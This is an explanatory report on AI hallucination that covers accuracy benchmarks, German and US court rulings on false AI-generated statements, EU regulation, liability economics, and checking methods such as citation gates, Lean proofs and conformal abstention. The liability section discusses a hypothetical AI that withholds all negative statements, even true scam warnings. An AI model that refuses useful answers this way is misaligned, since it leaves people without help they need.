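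Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met a larger share of the criteria than Astra for Law, so a test that measured only completeness would have ranked it higher, but it averaged more than 1.5 material hallucinations per task. A law firm would have good reason to prefer the system that leaves something out over the one that misstates the contracts. A supervising lawyer might miss either error, but only a misstatement gives the client a false statement.

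These results need two qualifications. The first is that Artificial Analysis uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to look for hallucinations, and OpenAI's models have by far the fewest. A model could be worse at spotting errors that resemble its own. Artificial Analysis found little favoritism among the three models that grade the criteria, one of which is also GPT-6 Sol, but grading criteria is a different task from looking for hallucinations. Favoritism could explain some of the gap between 0.03 and 0.75, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

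The other limitation is that the check looks only for statements that contradict the client's documents or have no basis in them. It does not check citations to cases or statutes, so a memo with an invented precedent could pass. The test is good evidence that some systems now rarely misstate documents they have been given, but it provides no evidence about how often they invent citations, the error that got Mata's lawyers into trouble.

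Scores also depend on who runs the test. On 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), another version of Harvey's benchmark, with 27.08% of tasks passed, but it isn't among the 15 highest entries in Artificial Analysis' ranking. Harvey's *BigLaw Bench Hallucinations* (2024) uses yet another measure, the share of sentences that contain a hallucinated claim. If 1% of sentences contain one, and the sentences are independent, about 63% of 100-sentence memos will contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The hallucination rate for the same memos could therefore be reported as 1% of sentences or 63% of memos.

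### What search, checking and longer reasoning can do

Web search gives a model facts that it never learned or that have changed since its training, but a model with search can still get many things wrong. Google DeepMind (2025) tests factual accuracy partly with one set of questions that models answer from memory and another that they answer with a search tool. Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the memory questions and 55% fewer on the search questions, where it still scored only 83.8%. The two sets contain different questions, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much search helps.

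Models with search can still hallucinate, partly because they have to know what to search for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP, which in AI usually means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that takes it to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will look up the wrong thing. A model can also find the right page and misreport it, as the legal tools and HalluHard's models did. Search is therefore better at preventing invented sources than misread ones.

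Checking the finished answer against its sources deals with misreading more directly. The pair of judges in the Harvey test could check a memo just as well before it reaches the client as after. When there is no source to check against, a system can compare two of its own answers, as in the SimpleQA experiment, but this can't catch an error the model makes both times.

The effect of longer reasoning is less consistent. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Fable 5.2 answers 77% of questions correctly at its high setting, 78% at the next and 79% at its maximum. Its net scores of 64, 65 and 67 mean that it answers about 13%, 13% and 12% of all questions incorrectly. Longer reasoning barely changes how often it errs, probably because reasoning can't recover a fact that the model never learned.

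In the legal tasks, more reasoning made the work more complete but did not reduce hallucinations. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 8.1% of tasks at medium reasoning and 15.0% at maximum, while its material hallucinations rose from 0.03 to 0.06 per task. That increase is roughly four hallucinations across the whole test and could be due to chance. Fable's material hallucinations rose from 0.56 to 0.75 per task, and the cost per task rose from $9.67 to $39.84.

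Reasoning may even make some models less cautious. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported at launch that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Google's previous model, Argon. Six days later, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) described Carbon as the least likely of the leading models to hallucinate. Different reasoning settings may explain the disagreement. The launch results in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) are for high reasoning, while the 4% hallucination rate that now puts Carbon first is for medium reasoning.

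OpenAI's figures from ordinary ChatGPT use show the opposite. GPT-5 made a major factual error in 11.6% of responses without reasoning and 4.8% with it. Those prompts allowed web search, so the model could use the extra reasoning time to look things up and compare what it found. Reasoning seems to help most when the model has something to check its ideas against.

### A year of progress

The original AA-Omniscience test shows the trend most clearly because it ran for about a year. When it appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The highest score rose to 33 in Artificial Analysis' spring 2026 ranking and to 44 in its last ranking before the new version replaced the test.

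One way some models improved was by learning more. In November 2025, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. By the autumn of 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and was wrong on about 24%. Its errors were half as common as GPT-5's, but its hallucination rate was still about 73%, so it was only slightly better at declining to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

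Google's models also became more cautious. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits part of Argon's gain in overall intelligence to fewer hallucinations. Argon's hallucination rate on the new test is about 4%, nearly the same as Carbon's.

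Scores on v1.1 aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The new version has half as many questions, and Artificial Analysis removed the ones that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. The difference between Fable 5.2's net score of 67 and the earlier 44 therefore doesn't measure a year's progress, although an easier test is unlikely to explain the higher score.

### How close to zero

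MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in the last ranking on the original test. It is small enough to run on a phone and can't have known many facts that only experts know, so it presumably got this rate by declining to answer nearly every question. On the new test, another very small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes third with 8%.

No system has avoided hallucinating entirely on any of these broad tests while still answering a useful share of the questions. Carbon comes closest on factual questions, answering roughly 2 in 100 incorrectly and about half or more correctly. On legal documents, the best systems produce a material hallucination about once in 30 tasks. Both results would have been surprising in November 2025, when nearly every model gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

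As errors become rarer, they become harder to count accurately. An AI model grades the answers on AA-Omniscience, and if it wrongly rejected 1% of Carbon's correct answers, those grading mistakes would account for between a fifth and a half of Carbon's apparent errors. The legal test is also small enough that a system could finish all 120 tasks without a material hallucination and still have a true rate of 1 task in 40.

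These tests also don't measure exactly what the zero-fabrication requirement forbids. AA-Omniscience grades a slightly wrong heating value the same as an invented court case. The Harvey check doesn't cover case law, and the news study counted invented details together with outdated ones. To show that it had nearly eliminated fabrication, a company would have to count invented sources, quotations, cases and events separately from other errors, and report how many questions its system had answered.

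## What courts and regulators require

Courts look at one false statement and ask whether it harmed someone and who is responsible, so they rarely need a hallucination rate to decide a case. When lawyers file cases invented by AI, courts sanction the people who used it. When AI makes false claims about a person or a business, courts ask whether the company that offers the system is liable. American courts usually ask whether the company was at least careless. German courts have ordered companies to stop such claims without deciding whether the companies were at fault.

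### A scam warning about the wrong company

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop, together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), which Google's search box suggested after the shop's name. An AI Overview, a summary written by Google's AI, appeared above the usual links. It began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the shop trapped customers in subscriptions, demanded money from people who had already paid, and often changed its name to be harder to trace. According to another overview six days later, the shop also sent bills for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that many people couldn't remember.

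The publishing house and a subsidiary, which the first overview also named, took Google to court. They said the AI had mixed them up with other companies and submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with those companies. Google offered no substantial evidence to the contrary. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about a different business and never mentioned the publishers.

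The publishers had complained to Google on 2 February, by letter and email. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days later, a search still produced similar text. Google asked for more information on 24 February. The overviews eventually changed, and new ones included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

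On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. The publishers had asked for an interim injunction, so the court did not consider damages.

### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

Under German law, someone whose reputation suffers from a false statement can demand that whoever made it stop, even if the false statement was not their fault. Search engines are partly exempt. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a company which only lists other people's web pages does not have to act until someone points out an obvious violation. It reasoned that no search engine could check the whole web in advance, and that nobody could find anything online without search engines.

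Google argued that this exemption covered its overviews because they only passed on content from other websites. The Munich court disagreed because the overviews answered the question with their own wording and headings, and above all because they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that Google had introduced the AI and that only Google could influence its algorithms. It added that AI summaries aren't necessary for using the internet, since ordinary links already let people find what they need.

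The court also worried that the exemption would leave the publishers with nobody to sue. The linked websites had never made the false claims, and Google would have had to remove only obvious violations.

The court found that Google could have checked the overviews by comparing them with the pages they were based on. This agrees with Kalai and Vempala's conclusion about errors in summaries. The expectation is fairly modest, since such a check would catch an invented link between two companies but not a falsehood that the AI had copied correctly from a website. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but it gave the court no evidence for this.

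Google's other main defense was that sensible users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can click on the links. The court replied that people are usually liable for a false statement even if readers could have found out it was false. German courts apply the same rule to newspapers, because many people read only the front page and a headline can make a complete claim by itself. The overviews also made complete claims by themselves, and the court found nothing in them to suggest they might be unreliable. It added that the overviews would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if users had to check every link.

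A clearer warning might have changed that part of the reasoning. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes that AI Overviews now end with "AI responses may include mistakes" in small gray type. The judgment doesn't make clear whether that line was there in January, and TCI Law doubts that such an inconspicuous warning would be enough.

### The limits of the Munich ruling

The publishers lost on two statements, including one that they worked with a debt collection company. The court expected Google to show that the seriously damaging factual claims were true, and complaints on customer review sites were not enough. But it didn't consider working with a debt collector damaging enough to apply this rule, so the publishers had to show that the statement was false, and they had not.

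The other was that the publishing house sold subscriptions dubiously and ran debt collection. The court said that this appeared in neither overview and was at most a conclusion readers might draw. That is hard to understand, because the first overview, which the judgment reproduces, ends with a warning about "a known scam" involving both practices.

The court also left open whether Google should have to check an overview only after someone complains about it. It saw no need to decide, because the publishers had complained. The ruling is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that Google must get every overview right the first time.

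The ruling also doesn't follow the distinction between fabrication and other hallucinations, because it depended on whether a false claim damaged someone's reputation. A chatbot that confuses two real companies may do unlawful harm even if it invents very little. Inventing a bookstore in Hong Kong breaks the zero-fabrication requirement, but there is no real business whose reputation could be damaged.

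Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). It had a month to do so, and TCI Law says it is not known whether it did. A full trial could also overturn the injunction, which is provisional.

### Other German rulings

Courts in Frankfurt and Hamburg had dealt with similar complaints in September 2025. In Frankfurt, a surgeon objected to an AI Overview. PPC Land reports that the court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful under competition law, but dismissed the case because this one was not false. The Hamburg case concerned a claim by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, that the campaign group Campact was funded with taxpayers' money. The court ordered xAI to stop making the claim.

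On 12 May 2026, a court in Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments such as Botox, after a consumer association sued over claims made by the chatbot on its website. The chatbot, which was meant to answer customers' questions and schedule appointments, had described the company's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the two doctors did not hold these titles. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct and ordered the company to stop making the claims.

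The court also ordered Aesthetify to pay €260 plus interest to Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question nationwide.

The Hamm ruling matters for anyone who installs a chatbot that another company developed. A clinic with two doctors can't retrain a language model, but it can restrict what its chatbot talks about, or give it a short list of the doctors' qualifications to copy from.

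In September 2026 a court in Aachen extended the Munich reasoning to AI Mode, the part of Google Search where AI writes longer answers. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor who had recently left a professorship at a university hospital. When people searched for his name and the German word for "suspended from work", AI Mode attributed to him another former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and employment lawsuits. He complained to Google twice, but Google declined to act. The court issued its order less than four weeks after he learned of the problem.

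The Aachen court thought Google could easily have checked the answer by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. The court said the AI would have identified the statements as false. That may well be true in this case, but asking an AI to check its own answers is risky in general, as Steven Schwartz found when he asked ChatGPT about a case it had invented. Comparing the answer with the original documents would be more reliable.

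In Vetrugno's view, set out in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich have reached the same conclusion under different statutes. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) more cautiously calls the subject an "emerging debate". The cautious description seems better while the Federal Court of Justice has yet to rule. In Munich and Aachen, Google had also ignored or rejected specific complaints, which made those cases easier to decide.

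### Two American cases

In the United States, a person who sues over a false statement normally has to prove that the speaker was at fault. Private individuals usually have to prove at least negligence. Public figures have to prove "actual malice", which the Supreme Court defined in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. The Court reasoned that errors are inevitable in free debate, and that people who had to pay for every error would be afraid to say true things. The argument against demanding zero hallucinations from AI systems is much the same.

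*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how much fault can matter. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. ChatGPT said that Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, had been accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. Riehl soon found out that this was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

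One reason was that OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, and that Riehl himself had not believed it.

Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI had promoted ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. But according to *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. The Georgia court also found no proof of negligence, because Walters hadn't shown what a reasonable company would have done differently. His lawyer suggested that a prudent company would not have released such a system at all. The court answered that this standard would impose strict liability, not negligence, and so rejected a legal version of the demand that AI systems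 stay off the market until they stop hallucinating.

The second case is still at an early stage. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements that he says its AI made about him between August and October 2025. They include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that he shot a man in the leg. He says the AI also made up sources. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

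Unlike Walters, Starbuck says he warned Google beforehand. In December 2023 he complained publicly about Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. A Google employee tried to help him, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had not succeeded and had resigned. He sent Google's lawyers two more letters in the summer of 2025, before any of the 22 statements.

On 24 July 2026, Adams, a judge in Delaware, refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. At this stage, she had to accept his factual allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win. Google relied on its warnings to users, as OpenAI had done, but Adams had no evidence of who had seen which warning. She also thought the letters might eventually show that the responsible people at Google knew about the false statements and did nothing.

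This low standard let Starbuck rely on a figure that could easily be a hallucination itself. He alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, and his source for the number is Google's AI. Google objected that he was relying on a system he accuses of constantly making things up. Adams replied that the figure might be true, which was enough for now.

Her decision is therefore weak evidence of who will win. Starbuck still has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that particular people at Google, not just the company as a whole, acted with actual malice. Google has also accepted only for the purposes of this motion that an AI system's output can be defamatory.

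### How fault changes the question

Under a rule based on fault, courts and regulators consider what precautions the company took before the error, what it knew and what its competitors do. If the rule doesn't depend on fault, they consider whether the statement is false and harmful and whether it counts as the company's own.

Suppose two companies' chatbots make the same false claim about a dentist and cause the same harm. One company checks every answer against its sources and has a very low hallucination rate, while the other checks nothing. A German court can order both companies to stop their chatbots from repeating the claim. Under an American negligence rule, the dentist might win against the careless company but lose against the careful one.

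After the Munich ruling, a Google spokesperson said the company works to ensure that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information", according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. That could be a useful defense against a negligence claim, but it did not address the Munich publishers' complaint, which was about overviews that were wrong.

The two legal systems also treat the absence of a human author differently. In Munich, part of the warning counted as opinion, which German law protects strongly. But the court gave Google's freedom of speech less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. In Georgia, it helped OpenAI that no person knew or suspected the statement was false.

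German law is less strict than this comparison suggests. A company has to stop making a false statement even if it was not at fault, but it normally has to pay damages only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Courts fine a company for breaking an injunction only if it was to blame for the breach. American courts are reluctant to forbid speech and mostly award money. The German rule therefore gets false statements removed faster, while the American rule can bring a larger payment to the few people who prove fault.

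### Accuracy under data protection law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) says that personal data must be accurate. That sounds like a demand for zero errors, but the rule goes on to require "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, taking into account what the data are for. The rule covers only information about living people, so the two publishers could not use it against Google.

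The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under the accuracy principle. The first, in April 2024, was on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI told him that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about him. OpenAI could have had ChatGPT say that it didn't know the date, which would have been sensible and would have satisfied the accuracy principle.

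The second complaint, in March 2025, was more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison, and mixed this with correct details such as his home town. By the time noyb complained to the Norwegian authority, OpenAI had given ChatGPT web search, and this update had stopped it from calling Holmen a murderer. noyb argued that the model might still contain the false information, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete it and to fine the company.

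European regulators have given less weight to warnings than the Georgia court did. A task force of data protection authorities wrote in May 2024 that users are likely to treat ChatGPT's output as accurate, and that telling them it may be wrong does not satisfy the accuracy principle.

The GDPR imposes a general duty of accuracy, but a company's liability for breaching it depends on fault. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities can fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach. In another ruling that month, the court held that a company can avoid paying compensation by proving that it wasn't responsible for the event that caused the harm.

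### Product rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, not perfect accuracy, and to maintain it throughout their lifetime. The instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. Customers and regulators can also hold a company to a figure it publishes, as in a Texas settlement over advertised accuracy.

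The "high-risk" category covers systems used for particular purposes, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because it answers questions. The category includes tools that help judges research the law but not tools that help lawyers do so, even though the lawyers in Mata were sanctioned after using a chatbot for legal research.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Munich court noted that the Act would not have helped the publishers anyway, because it only lets people complain to a supervisory authority.

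A separate EU law, the new directive on defective products, comes closer to strict liability. It expressly includes software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, which doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot must never make a mistake.

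The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, including injury, property damage and loss of data, but not the damage a false accusation does to someone's reputation. It may not cover harm caused by bad advice either. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction, but the court held that wrong information did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's false answer is a fault in the software or just wrong information, as in the newspaper case.

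### Whether strict liability means zero

Under strict liability, a company has to pay for every harmful hallucination, however careful it was. Economists who study liability usually treat this as a price on errors rather than a demand that the company's AI never hallucinate, though it may seem like one, because the company can still decide how many errors are worth preventing.

The company in the earlier example can cut its errors from 100 per million answers to 10, and then to 1. Suppose each step costs $20,000 per million answers, and each error does $1,000 of harm.

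| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Errors | Harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| First step | $20,000 | 10 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Both steps | $40,000 | 1 | $1,000 | $41,000 |

A company that pays for all the harm will take only the first step, because the second would cost $20,000 to prevent $9,000 of harm. It will make ten errors per million answers and compensate the victims. By this calculation, the right number of errors depends on how much harm each one does. If each error did $3,000 of harm, the second step would prevent $27,000 of harm and be worth taking.

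A negligence rule would lead to the same precautions if courts applied Learned Hand's formula correctly. Courts would require the first step and excuse the company for not taking the second. But the ten victims would get nothing. A court would also have to work out which precautions were worthwhile, whereas under strict liability the company does this itself, and it probably knows more about its own system than a court does.

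Strict liability can still keep a product off the market. Suppose the company in the table earns $25,000 per million answers before it pays for precautions and harm. Under negligence it makes $5,000, because the victims bear the remaining $10,000 of harm. Under strict liability it loses $5,000 and has to raise its prices or withdraw the product. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that a negligence rule controls how carefully people act, while strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity they engage in. Withdrawing the product makes sense if its harm exceeds its value, but a product can make errors and still be worth more than the harm it does.

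Having to pay compensation gives a company a weaker incentive to prevent errors when few victims sue. If only one in 20 does, the company expects to pay $50 for an error that does $1,000 of harm. The first precaution would then cost $20,000 and save only $4,500 in compensation, so the company would take none. This is a serious problem for the small, scattered falsehoods that worry Wachter and colleagues, because people often don't notice them and hardly anyone would sue over a wrong date.

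Liability can also make a company too cautious. TCI Law describes a hypothetical AI that avoids all negative statements about companies and people so that its maker is never liable. Someone who asked it whether a suspicious email was a scam would get no useful answer. A company that pays for each false warning, but receives nothing when a true warning saves someone's money, has a reason to withhold both. Because withholding a warning can also cause harm, strict liability is harder to justify for statements than for exploding batteries.

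An injunction like the one in Munich is a sanction, in the sense the legal scholar Robert Cooter used in 1984. He distinguished a sanction, which punishes people for doing what the law forbids, from a price, which they pay for doing something it permits. The court barred Google from repeating any of the statements in the order, so Google can't keep calling the publisher a scam and simply pay €250,000 each time.

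That demand is much easier to meet than a general ban on hallucination, because Google knows which statements it has to prevent. It can block them, check for them, or stop showing overviews for the searches that produce them. The order includes no method for preventing the next false claim about another company, which nobody has complained about yet.

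## What a realistic target would be

To prevent false statements, a company needs a target it can test in advance. A single error rate for every kind of statement would be a poor target, because a program can quickly check whether a court case exists but not whether a rash will clear by itself. A workable standard would probably require zero errors where a program can check the answer and allow a stated error rate elsewhere.

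### Sources and quotations

A check for invented sources runs after the model drafts an answer and before the reader sees it. A conventional program picks out each citation and searches a database for its title, authors and year. If the program finds a matching record, the citation goes through. Otherwise, the program deletes the citation, sends the draft back to the model or adds a note for the reader that it couldn't find the source. The check doesn't use the model's own output as evidence that a source exists, so ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* existed would not have changed the result.

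Scientific journals could use such a gate. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed for references to papers that don't exist. They found such references in one in 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references*. The sharpest rise came in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading, though the timing doesn't prove that AI invented any particular reference.

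A gate that blocks citations missing from a database also blocks some genuine sources. Suppose a model invents 1 in 1,000 of its citations, and the database lacks 1% of real works. Out of 100,000 citations, the gate will block 100 inventions and 999 real works, so about nine in ten of the blocked citations are genuine. Deleting them all would deprive readers of many obscure but useful sources. It may be better to keep them and warn that the sources might not exist, which still meets the zero-fabrication requirement.

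The program also needs a rule for near matches. In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial on academic freedom by three editors of the journal that ran it. Retraction Watch reports that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references named nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written. The program would pass such a reference if it searched only for the scholar's name, but if it required every detail to match, it would reject a real article over a misspelled name.

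A real source can also be a bad one. Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. A second lookup, in a list of retractions, would catch the retracted papers. Checking whether a source supports the claim is much harder, because the checker has to understand both. Medical authors get this seriously wrong in about 8% of their citations.

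For quotations, the program searches the cited document for the exact words. This would catch most of the made-up quotations that courts now see, but not one that replaces "not" with an ellipsis, because the words on either side still match. It can also miss a wrong attribution. New York University Press recently withdrew C. W. Howell's *Designer Science*, a history of the intelligent design movement. According to Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent*, Howell had mistaken a passage in a court ruling for the words of Michael Behe, a professor at Lehigh University. A program that compared the passage with the ruling would have found the words there and missed the error.

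### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or AI systems write a proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers, some to repair a proof and one to update a citation.

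About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean. This is weak evidence that Lean made the difference, because all three withdrawals came from a single error, which could easily have fallen by chance among the more than half of papers without Lean code. The better reason to trust the Lean check is that Lean's kernel doesn't accept a proof broken by a sign error.

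The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem proved is the one intended. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless programmer may forget the word "positive". In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove than the original is more dangerous, because the kernel may accept the proof.

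Code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. By Xena's count, around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) pointed out that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

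A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements easily, but not always. The AI company Axiom used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the most complicated groups. Running the check can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

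Finally, the checker may have a bug. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, that Ramana Kumar published in July 2026 with help from AI. The kernel accepted it because of a flaw in its own code, which the developers fixed within an hour of receiving a report. A separately written checker, nanoda, didn't have this flaw, but Kumar showed that a proof could exploit it together with a different flaw in nanoda. Lean (2026) therefore advises anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update both checkers.

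It is still reasonable to require zero errors from all these checks, provided that the requirement covers only what the program tests. A company can promise that every citation it marks as "found" matched a database record, but the match is no basis for promising that the source supports the claim. Readers may take "found" to mean "correct", as lawyers may have done with the advertisement for "hallucination-free" linked citations.

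### A study aid and a drug dose

Most statements have no such gate, so the tolerated error rate has to depend on the stakes. John D. Cook's *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* recommends weighing the consequences of an error against the effort of checking for it. Both are small for a picture, since anyone can see whether it looks right, but large when someone who can't program asks AI for the code of a safety-critical system.

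A third cost is that of giving no answer. Let W be the cost of a wrong answer, N the cost of no answer, C the cost of a check, and q the probability that the answer is wrong. If the check catches every error, and the system withholds any answer that fails, the expected costs are:

- qW for answering without a check
- C + qN for checking first
- N for withholding the answer

Checking is therefore better than answering straight away when q is above C/(W − N), and better than withholding when q is below 1 − C/N. These conditions extend the earlier formula for the correctness threshold by adding the option to check. The table applies them, with made-up costs, to a student revising history and a nurse who needs a drug dose.

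| | Study aid | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (W) | $2 | $50,000 |
| No answer (N) | $0.50 | $20 |
| Check (C) | $0.20 | $5 |
| Answer without a check if the risk of error is below | 13% | 0.01% |
| Withhold without a check if the risk of error is above | 60% | 75% |

At a 5% risk of error, an unchecked history answer costs 10 cents on average and a checked one about 23 cents, so the student is better off without the check. An unchecked dose costs $2,500 on average and a checked one $6. Even a system that is wrong only once in 1,000 answers shouldn't give the nurse an unchecked dose. When the stakes are higher, the system should check more rather than decline to answer more often, because the nurse still needs to know the dose. In an emergency with no time for a check, a probable answer might be better than none.

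These averages don't show how much errors differ in severity. Abridge, a company that sells AI for writing medical notes, grades unsupported claims by their likely effect on the patient. It ranks slight dosing errors among the most severe because they are hard to notice. A pharmacist might question a dose ten times too high but not one that is 20% too high. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk et al., 2026) adapts an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail and ranks them by how dangerous they are. With either approach, a hospital could tolerate many misspelled street names but almost no wrong doses.

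### Bounding the error rate in advance

The calculation for the nurse requires the probability that an answer is wrong, and models' own estimates of it are often far too low. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, can turn even a poor confidence score into a bound on errors by testing the score on questions with known answers. In 2024 Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it to decide when a language model should abstain, a method called conformal abstention. They scored each answer by how well it agreed with the model's other answers to the same question.

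A company that wants to give wrong answers to at most 1% of questions could start with 999 questions typical of its users. Experts grade the model's answers, and the company raises the confidence cutoff until the system answers few enough of the questions wrongly. The rule is

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of test questions, k is the number the system answers wrongly, and α is the tolerated rate. With 999 questions and a rate of 1%, k can be at most 9.

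The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the system getting the next user's question wrong. In that case there would be at most 10 wrong answers among 1,000 questions. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is as likely as any of them to be one of the ten, so its chance of getting a wrong answer is at most 1%. This holds however bad the confidence scores are, although bad scores make the system abstain more often.

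The weak point is the assumption that new questions resemble the test questions. It fails if a new drug reaches the market, the company starts selling in another country, or someone writes questions to trick the system. It failed in Moon's experiment, where a cutoff set on one collection of questions did badly on another. The company also has to repeat the test when it changes the model.

Even if the assumption holds, the bound limits only the average error rate. If 1% of the questions are about doses for children, the system could get all of them wrong and still meet the bound. The error rate is also a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer, so a system that answers only one question in ten could meet the bound with one in ten of its answers wrong.

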